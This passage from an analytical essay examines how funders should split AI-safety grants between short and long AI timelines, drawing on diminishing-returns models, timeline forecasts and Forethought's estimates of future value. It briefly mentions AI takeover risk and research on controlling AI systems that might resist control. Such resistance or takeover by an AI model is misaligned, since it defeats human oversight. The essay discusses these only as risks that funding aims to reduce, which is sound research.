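At a curvature of 0.375, a crash that halves donors' spending raises the value of the next dollar by 30%. If the crash also cuts other spending on health enough to raise that value by a further 25%, the total rise is 62%, and an investor should use a curvature of about 0.7. The Open Philanthropy staff member who replied to Trammell accepted the distinction but thought it very unlikely that the correction would raise the curvature above 1.

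A related problem arises when an estimate covers only some of the money. If one group of funders spends x and others spend a fixed amount O on the same work, the curvature that the group observes is

η × x / (x + O)

The funder should apply η to total spending on the same work, including spending by governments and companies. If returns are logarithmic in a total of $3 billion, of which philanthropists provide $1 billion, the returns to philanthropic spending have a curvature of only 0.33. A researcher who measured that figure might wrongly conclude that returns hardly diminish.

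Trammell's correction bears mainly on how many AI shares to hold. A funder dividing grants today can take other people's spending as given.

### Adding up many projects

The same staff member had a more general reason to expect low curvature. A funder with more money can spread it over more projects, so the value of its next dollar falls more slowly than it would within a single project. For example, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, can start with the poorest region that is cheap to reach and then move to the next poorest. Even if the curvature for each household is 1, the curvature for the charity as a whole can be much lower.

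Suppose a funder can support many equally important projects, each with logarithmic returns. The first project has no money, and each one after it already has a fixed amount more than the one before. The funder tops up the projects with the least money to a common level. Doubling that level takes four times the budget, because twice as many projects need money and the average top-up is twice as large. The projects' combined returns therefore have a curvature of 0.5.

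Trammell derives that, whatever the curvature of a single project, the total curvature is half as large when existing funding rises steadily from one project to the next. If many projects start at nearly the same level of funding, the total curvature is less than half that of a single project. If there is only a fixed number of identical projects, it is no lower than that of a single project, because there are no new projects to fund.

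He considers this one of the few arguments that could settle the question of risk by itself, though he doubts that it clearly outweighs the reasons for caution. It needs care when applied to timelines, because the best ratio between "soon" and "later" spending depends on the curvature within each scenario. A funder who also supports global health can stop funding AI safety when the next dollar would do more good buying bed nets, but this changes its total spending on AI safety, not that curvature. Only variety among the projects within a scenario reduces the curvature. Urgent work on technical safety, security and policy provides some variety, but less when the projects compete for the same few experienced people.

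### If each dollar removes the same share of the risk

Trammell also works through a simple model of catastrophic risk. Each unit of spending adds a safeguard, the safeguards fail independently and with equal probability, and a catastrophe happens only if they all fail. Write b for the risk without any spending and r for the share of the remaining risk that is left after one more unit. After x units, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

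U(x) = 1 − b × r^x

The next unit is worth b × r^x × ln(1/r), and the curvature is

−x × U″(x) / U′(x) = x × ln(1/r)

The curvature is therefore proportional to total spending, starting at zero and rising without limit. If each $1 billion removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the curvature is 0.22 at $1 billion, 1 at about $4.5 billion and 2.2 at $10 billion.

Since r^x is the share of the original risk that remains, the curvature also equals minus the logarithm of that share. A funder can therefore estimate it without knowing r or b:

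| Share of the original risk already removed | Curvature η |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 63% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.3 |

In this model, anyone who thinks that AI safety spending has so far removed less than 63% of the risk should expect a curvature below 1. The best split also depends on the size of the pool. If "soon" has a probability of 40% and "later" 60%, the original risk is the same in both, and each $1 billion removes a fifth of the remaining risk, then "later" should get about $1.8 billion more than "soon". A pool of $1 billion should therefore go entirely to "later", while a pool of $10 billion should go 41% to "soon" and 59% to "later".

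Real safeguards are neither equal nor independent, which weakens the model. Funders try to pay for the best ones first, and several may fail for the same reason, so later spending probably removes a smaller share of the risk. If each doubling of spending, rather than each extra $1 billion, removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the curvature is 1.3 at every level of spending. For a young field, the curvature is therefore above 1 under this assumption but below 1 under the original one, and it is hard to tell from experience which assumption is right.

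### The returns in a published spending model

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model how fast funders should spend. They assume that the yearly growth of research rises with spending to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget multiplies growth by 1.23. For influence over AI developers, they use a power of 0.2. These powers imply curvatures of 0.7 and 0.8 within a given year. Their 90% ranges for curvature are 0.4 to 0.9 for research and 0.5 to 0.9 for influence. These ranges exclude within-year returns that are logarithmic (a curvature of 1) or diminish faster.

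Research and influence then raise the chance of success along an S-shaped curve. Early progress has little effect, the middle of the curve is steep, and the last improvements again add little. Cook and Corlouer report how the overall chance of success, with distant dates discounted, changes with the money that funders start with. The last column follows from their results:

| Starting money | Discounted chance of success | Gain per doubling since the row above |
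| --- | --- | --- |
| $40 million | 4.4% | |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 1.4 points |
| $2 billion | 21.9% | 5.5 points |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 9.8 points |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 10.6 points |

Above about $2 billion, each doubling adds roughly 10 points, much as with logarithmic returns. Below that, each doubling is worth more than the last, so the curvature is less than 1. The model has no logarithm built in, so its nearly logarithmic returns over such a wide range are encouraging for the proportional split. But the result depends on inputs that Cook guessed, some after only five minutes' thought. Cook and Corlouer also expected returns to diminish less steeply in future, because in 2022 funders seemed short of people to vet grants and of projects that could grow.

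### How much money the field can absorb

Spending has since grown enough to test that expectation. The amounts in the *ai safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, although these totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. If nothing else had changed, that increase would cut the value of the next dollar by about 70% with logarithmic returns, or by 36% at a curvature of 0.375.

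Coefficient Giving, whose commitments are growing about as fast, doesn't describe a collapse of that kind. It reports many exciting opportunities, and most of its grants above $20 million for AI safety and other catastrophic risks date from 2026. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist control. It also renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four years. These groups evidently have plans to spend the money, but that shows only that they can absorb it. It will take years to find out whether the new work is as good as the old.

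In October 2025, Coefficient Giving told outside donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it could typically recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money. This is a rare published figure for cost-effectiveness at the margin, but it doesn't measure how quickly returns fall as spending grows. Part of the gap exists because Good Ventures declines some kinds of grant, such as those to certain conservative policy groups. Some grantees also want most of their money to come from other sources, so a dollar from a new donor can allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. A new donor would have these advantages however quickly returns fell.

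Coefficient Giving also estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. That suggests AI safety could become a much larger field, but doesn't show what the extra money would achieve.

The tightest limit on AI safety spending currently seems to be staff. In its May 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. When it can't fill a position, that money is usually delayed by another year. A note to the post says founders are also scarce, although grantmakers with more time can seek them out.

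The writer Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well, and asked why a funder with so much money needed more staff to fund these groups. The post's author answered that some groups want other donors or are waiting for a review, and that others could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

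That last reason is an example of diminishing returns. It also shows that a shortage of grantmakers can limit a funder without limiting the field. Topping up five known groups takes little staff time, but Alexander's $50 million is only about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Creating new organisations takes far more work per dollar. Until a funder has the people to do it, its next dollar may achieve little, so its returns fall steeply this year but should fall more slowly as it hires. Coefficient Giving's two posts were also appeals, one for donors and the other for applicants, so it had reason to stress the good that more donors and applicants could do.

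Spending on computing power could make the shortage of staff less limiting. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and for higher salaries to compete for talent. If AI systems can do more of the research, funders can buy more work without waiting for people to train, which lowers the curvature. The benefit would be greatest for urgent work, which leaves the least time for hiring. It would be smaller if the main shortage were still of founders and researchers who can judge what is worth doing.

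### What data would settle the matter

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments grew roughly sixfold between 2024 and 2026. This would be a good test of how quickly returns fall if Coefficient Giving had scored its weakest successful grants on the same scale in both years. If nothing else changed, the weakest 2026 grants should be about 51% as good per dollar as the weakest 2024 grants at a curvature of 0.375, 17% at a curvature of 1, and 3% at a curvature of 2.

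However, Coefficient Giving says that AI progress has also given safety researchers better tools, drawn more qualified people into the field and increased political interest. If these changes made every grant three times as valuable, logarithmic returns would also leave the 2026 grants about half as good as those of 2024. A comparison across years would then wrongly suggest a curvature near 0.375.

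Scores from a single round would avoid this problem. A funder could rate all the proposals it receives, including those it rejects, and work out how far its standard would fall if it had twice the money. A fall of 23% would indicate a curvature of 0.375, and a fall of half would indicate 1. Errors in the ratings would exaggerate the differences between proposals, which would make the curve too steep. To correct for this, the funder could check several years later whether the grants it had rated highest did better than those that barely passed.

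Open Philanthropy staff were already working on curvature estimates for other areas in 2023, but didn't want to publish their preliminary results. Trammell worried that where impact is hard to measure, such estimates would partly reflect theoretical arguments the estimators already believed. One person working on them told him that they had given some weight to an argument for logarithmic utility, which Trammell considers mistaken. Ratings of actual proposals would be less open to this problem, especially if the raters didn't know what the scores were for. To choose between timelines, the funder would need to rate urgent and slow work separately, since a shortage of time should make the returns to urgent work fall faster.

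## How reliable estimates of timelines and impact are

Even a funder who knows the curvature exactly needs a probability and an impact weight for each timeline scenario. Published estimates differ so much that a funder could justify almost any split of $100 million by choosing among them. Forecasters revised their probabilities sharply in November 2026, and few people have tried to estimate the impact weights.

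### The November forecasts

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

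Their main evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 凤凰网. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the extra speed, which implies that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). It also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence.

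Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from this in several ways. If the recent rate of progress continues linearly, a superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027. If they instead extend the trend in how much staff at AI companies say AI speeds up their work, the date is mid-2028. Their full model's median is February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate.

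In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then came to doubt what people inferred from them. METR's conclusion about training compute leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments.

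Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up researchers as much as they say. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli had earlier shown that a sevenfold speedup could account for the AI-driven part of the acceleration, but he now points out that this would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies researchers work only 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 10–12% faster. The survey covered a different company and compared new AI with older AI, so it probably understates the total effect at Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

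His other main objection, which matters more to a funder, is that a lack of data may still hold back an AI in other fields even if it is superhuman at AI research. METR's study provides no evidence about this, so it gives people who already expected progress to stall there no reason to change their minds.

Other observers moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project, but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, who wrote about altruistic investing in 2013, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

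### Crowds and expert panels

Larger groups gave later dates, although they made their forecasts before METR's report. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question that Barnett (2020) posed. The system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions. Between July and October 2026, the median answer was November 2030. The crowd gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after October 2036.

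The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panellists when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, said 2047.

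The table lists these forecasts alongside two from Toby Ord's early-2026 essay on broad timelines. The panel's figures are the 80% chance multiplied by the experts' distribution of dates.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Chance of arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | The same | 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033, 76% by January 2037 |
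| Metaculus, July–October 2026 | General AI | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
| Ord, early 2026 | Doubles the rate of progress and could take over if misaligned | About 20% within five years, 50% by 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI that most of the panel accepts | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |

Some of the spread comes from how the milestones are defined. A definition may require a panel to agree that the milestone has passed, which can take years, and may also require low cost. A funder needs to know when money for urgent work stops helping, and none of these milestones marks exactly that date. Mowshowitz separates several meanings of "timelines", including the time until AI has a given ability, until it has some effect in the physical world and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The last could come before most of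 the milestones in the table, or well after them.

The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the milestone beyond 2027, a 50% forecast would fall to 37.5% once a funder accounted for that chance.

### How far the forecasts have moved

Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by American presidential term: a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By November, the lowest estimate from Kokotajlo's group was 35% before 2028, which was higher than his earlier 28% for the current term, even though that term ends a year later.

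These forecasts have moved both later and earlier. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's median for AI able to do nearly all remote jobs was 2027 a few years ago and has since moved to a later date. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

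The group's forecasts changed little in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared three ways of predicting when AI could replace a company's programmers, based on the length of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that Kokotajlo's probability of AI surpassing top experts by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%.

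METR's estimate three months later surprised the group. Even its most aggressive August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The three methods had agreed partly because they relied on the same model of how research works, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Metaculus forecasters also reversed direction. Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025 and October 2033 by October 2025, and the median has since returned to 2030. In late October 2025, the page for a related question by Anthony (2020) showed the middle half of the forecast running from October 2028 to June 2045.

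If a forecaster's revisions always went the same way, a funder could improve on the forecast by adjusting it further in that direction in advance. The recent reversals give little support for doing so. The longer-term trend gives more support, since a chart in Ord's essay shows that the average forecast wait on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

### What forecasters' records show

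In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that what those leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

The table includes several of his examples and one from the expert panel. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most.

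| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
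| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

These misses are a good reason to distrust the panel's date of 2050, since many of the same people made both kinds of forecast. How much earlier the date should be is less clear. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to need until 2030 to score 97% on FrontierMath. It scored 94% about 13 months later, so progress was roughly four times as fast as expected. The same correction would move the panel's median from 2050 to about 2032. But AI's ability to do almost every office job may not improve at the same rate as its mathematics scores, and revenue beat its forecast by only months.

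The misses are also not fully independent, because they come from one short period. Todd says a major reason for his own was not knowing whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Someone who guessed right about that trend could beat most forecasters on every test without knowing any more than they did about what happens after 2027.

The forecasters have so far underestimated what AI can do, but they did well on the questions closest to transformative AI. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

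Track records also test early forecasts before late ones. We already know that forecasts of transformative AI by 2025 were wrong, but can't yet show that a forecast of 2050 was too early. The AI Futures Project, unusually, has written a detailed scenario that people can check against events as they happen. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measures they had predicted were improving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario places the period from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

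These records suggest that the panel's forecasts should move earlier. Until November, they also suggested that the scenario's dates should move somewhat later, but METR's estimate then put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland and colleagues. The records therefore make a narrow bet on 2050 look worse than a narrow bet on 2028, but they don't support either bet.

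### Forethought's estimates of impact

An impact weight depends on how much a given sum reduces risk in a scenario and how much that reduction is worth. Forethought's January 2026 note on short timelines focuses on the second factor. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would go well without one, so reducing the risk by one percentage point can be worth more under one timeline than another.

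Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future if there is no takeover. They multiplied the chances of clearing each of a series of hurdles. The table lists Mia's estimate first, then Will's.

| Hurdle | AI research automated by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
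| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

For the first hurdle, Mia considered which country might gain a decisive advantage. If AI research is automated by 2027, she gives China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk that a tiny group would then take control. She gives the United States an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup. The combined risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. On longer timelines, the risk of an American coup falls because people have more time to prepare, but China becomes more likely to lead.

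The future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Mia's figures, and 54% more by Will's. Compared with 2045, the published advantage of 2035 is 93% for Mia and 58% for Will. Mia's 93% seems to contain an arithmetic error, because her four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting this would reduce the advantage to about 75%.

By these figures, someone working on takeover risk should prefer the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the risk there by 29–54% more than in 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this threshold. It is less sure that funders do, because the field could not spend most of its money effectively before the end of 2027, while a longer wait would let organisations grow and might let funders hire AI researchers in large numbers. It therefore thinks people can affect takeover risk most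 on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work at the shorter end and funding at the longer.

The advice is different for grants that would improve the future only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, such as grants for preventing coups. Forethought thinks humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on longer timelines, so it tentatively recommends that people doing such work focus on timelines of more than ten years. It doesn't know whether the future is easier to improve on those timelines, since safety researchers may have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

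Mia and Will differ fivefold on the absolute value of the future but largely agree on the ratios between timelines, and only the ratios affect how to split funding. Their agreement is modest evidence that the ratios are right, because they discussed the considerations with each other and describe most of the numbers as guesses. They expected longer timelines to look best until they considered how much more likely China would be to lead in them. They also say that if they had made the estimates on another day, they could easily have ranked short timelines highest.

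The estimate also depends on what "later" means. If it means 2035, the future is worth 65–78% as much when AI comes soon as when it comes later. If it is equally likely to mean 2035 or 2045, the figure rises to 79% by Will's numbers and 97% by Mia's, using the corrected product.

### Do short timelines offer more impact?

A commenter who agrees with much of Ord's essay still thinks most people in AI safety should focus on short timelines. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter argues that the field is more neglected now than it will be later, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. Short timelines are also riskier, so the commenter thinks most kinds of work can achieve more if timelines are short.

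A small funder has good reason to favour short timelines if other funders neglect them, but that neglect shouldn't raise the impact weight in a proportional split, because log utility already accounts for it. The weight should compare the impact of spending on short and long timelines when total spending on each is equal.

Differences in risk can favour funding work on either short or long timelines. Suppose a grant improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by the same small proportion in either scenario. The reduction in risk is then proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the initial risk, so it is largest when r is 50%. If the risk is 50% under short timelines and 10% under long ones, the grant reduces risk 2.8 times as much under short timelines. If the risk is 95% under short timelines and 50% under long ones, it reduces risk about a fifth as much under short timelines. This gives pessimists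 a reason to work on long timelines, where they still have a reasonable chance of succeeding, and optimists a reason to work on short ones, which contain most of the danger they see.

People who favour planning for long timelines argue that international agreements may need many successive steps, and that a later American government may be more receptive to regulation. The usual reply is that a funder can switch from short timelines to long ones if AI doesn't arrive soon, but can't make the opposite switch. That reply is weak for slow work that loses value if it starts late.

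The commenter's strongest point for a funder may be that work aimed at short timelines also helps if AI comes later, more than the reverse. Let t be the value of urgent work in the later scenario, as a fraction of the value of work designed for it. If slow work is useless when AI comes soon, the log-utility funder with probabilities of 40% and 60% and equal weights should spend this much on urgent work, up to the whole $100 million:

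$40 million / (1 − t)

If urgent work has no value when AI comes later, the funder should use the usual 40/60 split between urgent and slow work. If urgent work is half as useful as slow work in that scenario, the funder should spend $80 million of a $100 million budget on it. This provides the equivalent of $80 million if AI comes soon and $60 million if it comes later, the same later amount as when urgent work has no value there. If slow work is also a quarter as useful as urgent work when AI comes soon, the split becomes 60/40. Nobody seems to have measured these fractions, and in this example they affect the split as much as a large change in the forecast would.

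### What the published numbers imply for $100 million

"Soon" here means before about 2031, so that the forecasts can be compared. Ord gives this roughly a 20% chance, and Metaculus gave it about 50%. The table's other two probabilities are rough extrapolations from published forecasts. The expert panel's 20% by 2039 suggests about 5% by 2031, and the top of Lifland and colleagues' range, 65% before 2028, suggests perhaps 80% by then if nobody slows AI down.

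An equal reduction in risk is worth 0.65 to 0.78 times as much if AI comes soon as if it comes in 2035, according to Forethought's figures. Guesses in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 survey put present work at 0.5 to 3 times as relevant to the early problem as to the later one. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives impact weights for "soon" from about 0.32 to 2.3. The table shows how much of the $100 million should go to "soon", in millions of dollars, with log utility and with nearly linear returns (a curvature of 0.1). It assumes that each grant helps in only one scenario.

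| Chance of "soon" | Log, weight 0.32 | Log, weight 1 | Log, weight 2.3 | Near-linear, weight 0.32 | Near-linear, weight 1 | Near-linear, weight 2.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 7 | 20 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 24 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 80% | 56 | 80 | 90 | 92 | 100 | 100 |

With log utility, the published inputs give "soon" anywhere from $2 million to $90 million. With near-linear returns, nearly every cell gives "soon" almost all of the money or almost none. Estimates within the AI Futures Project range from 35% to 65%, which is enough to switch between these two results. If "soon" means before 2028 and the weights are equal, a near-linear funder gives it almost nothing at 35% and almost everything at 65%.

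Across the whole table, the probability of "soon" matters more than the impact weight. Going from 5% to 80% multiplies the odds of "soon" by 76, while going from the lowest weight to the highest multiplies its value by only 7. But a funder making a single split can average the forecasts it finds credible. These four average 39%, close to the 40% in the running example. At 40%, going from the lowest weight to the highest raises the log share for "soon" from $18 million to $61 million, so the impact weight is the more important uncertainty for this funder.

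Weights are also harder to average, because the result depends on which scenario is the denominator. The mean of 0.32, 1 and 2.3 is 1.2, which favours "soon". Written as the weight of "later" relative to "soon", the same estimates are 3.1, 1 and 0.43, and their mean is 1.5, which favours "later". To avoid this, the funder has to estimate the good that money does in each scenario on a common scale and average those amounts before taking the ratio. Forethought's fivefold disagreement about absolute values didn't matter for either author's own ratios, but it does affect how much each author's view counts in this average.

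With log utility and equal weights, putting 40% of the budget on "soon" and 60% on "later" wastes the equivalent of 9% of the budget if the right probability of "soon" is 20%, and 28% if it is 5% or 80%. Following the panel and splitting the budget 5/95 wastes 85% if the right probability is 80%. If returns are linear and the right probability is 80%, the 40/60 split loses 45% of the possible value, while putting everything on "later" loses 75%. Estimates of timelines and impact are not currently reliable enough to justify the largest bets with the whole pool.

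### Evidence that would narrow the estimates

The next two years will test the November forecasts. All of Lifland and colleagues' methods predict a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2028. If nobody has built one by the end of that year, and there has been no deliberate slowdown, those predictions will have been too early. Mowshowitz would find that surprising but not shocking. Before then, Anthropic could publish how quickly its computing power for experiments has grown, which would answer much of Tadepalli's first objection, and METR could repeat its study at other companies. AI companies could also ask staff what they would give up to keep their AI tools, since Tadepalli suspects that people exaggerate when asked to state the benefit as a multiple.

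To estimate how quickly AI can take over work outside AI research, forecasters need to track its performance in fields where success is hard to check and data is slow to collect, because evidence about AI research will not settle the question. They could also give separate probabilities for a world with a deliberate slowdown and one without, so that a funder could combine them using its own judgment of how politically likely a slowdown is.

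Even simple surveys would help in estimating impact weights, because the published numbers come from so few people. Several groups could independently estimate Forethought's hurdles and the factor it left unquantified, which is how much risk a given sum removes in each scenario. Grantmakers could estimate what another $10 million would buy for urgent work and for slow work. They could also check how much of the work funded by 2023 grants to prepare for AI arriving by 2026 is still useful, which would give a first measurement of t. Funders already have most of the records they would need for this.
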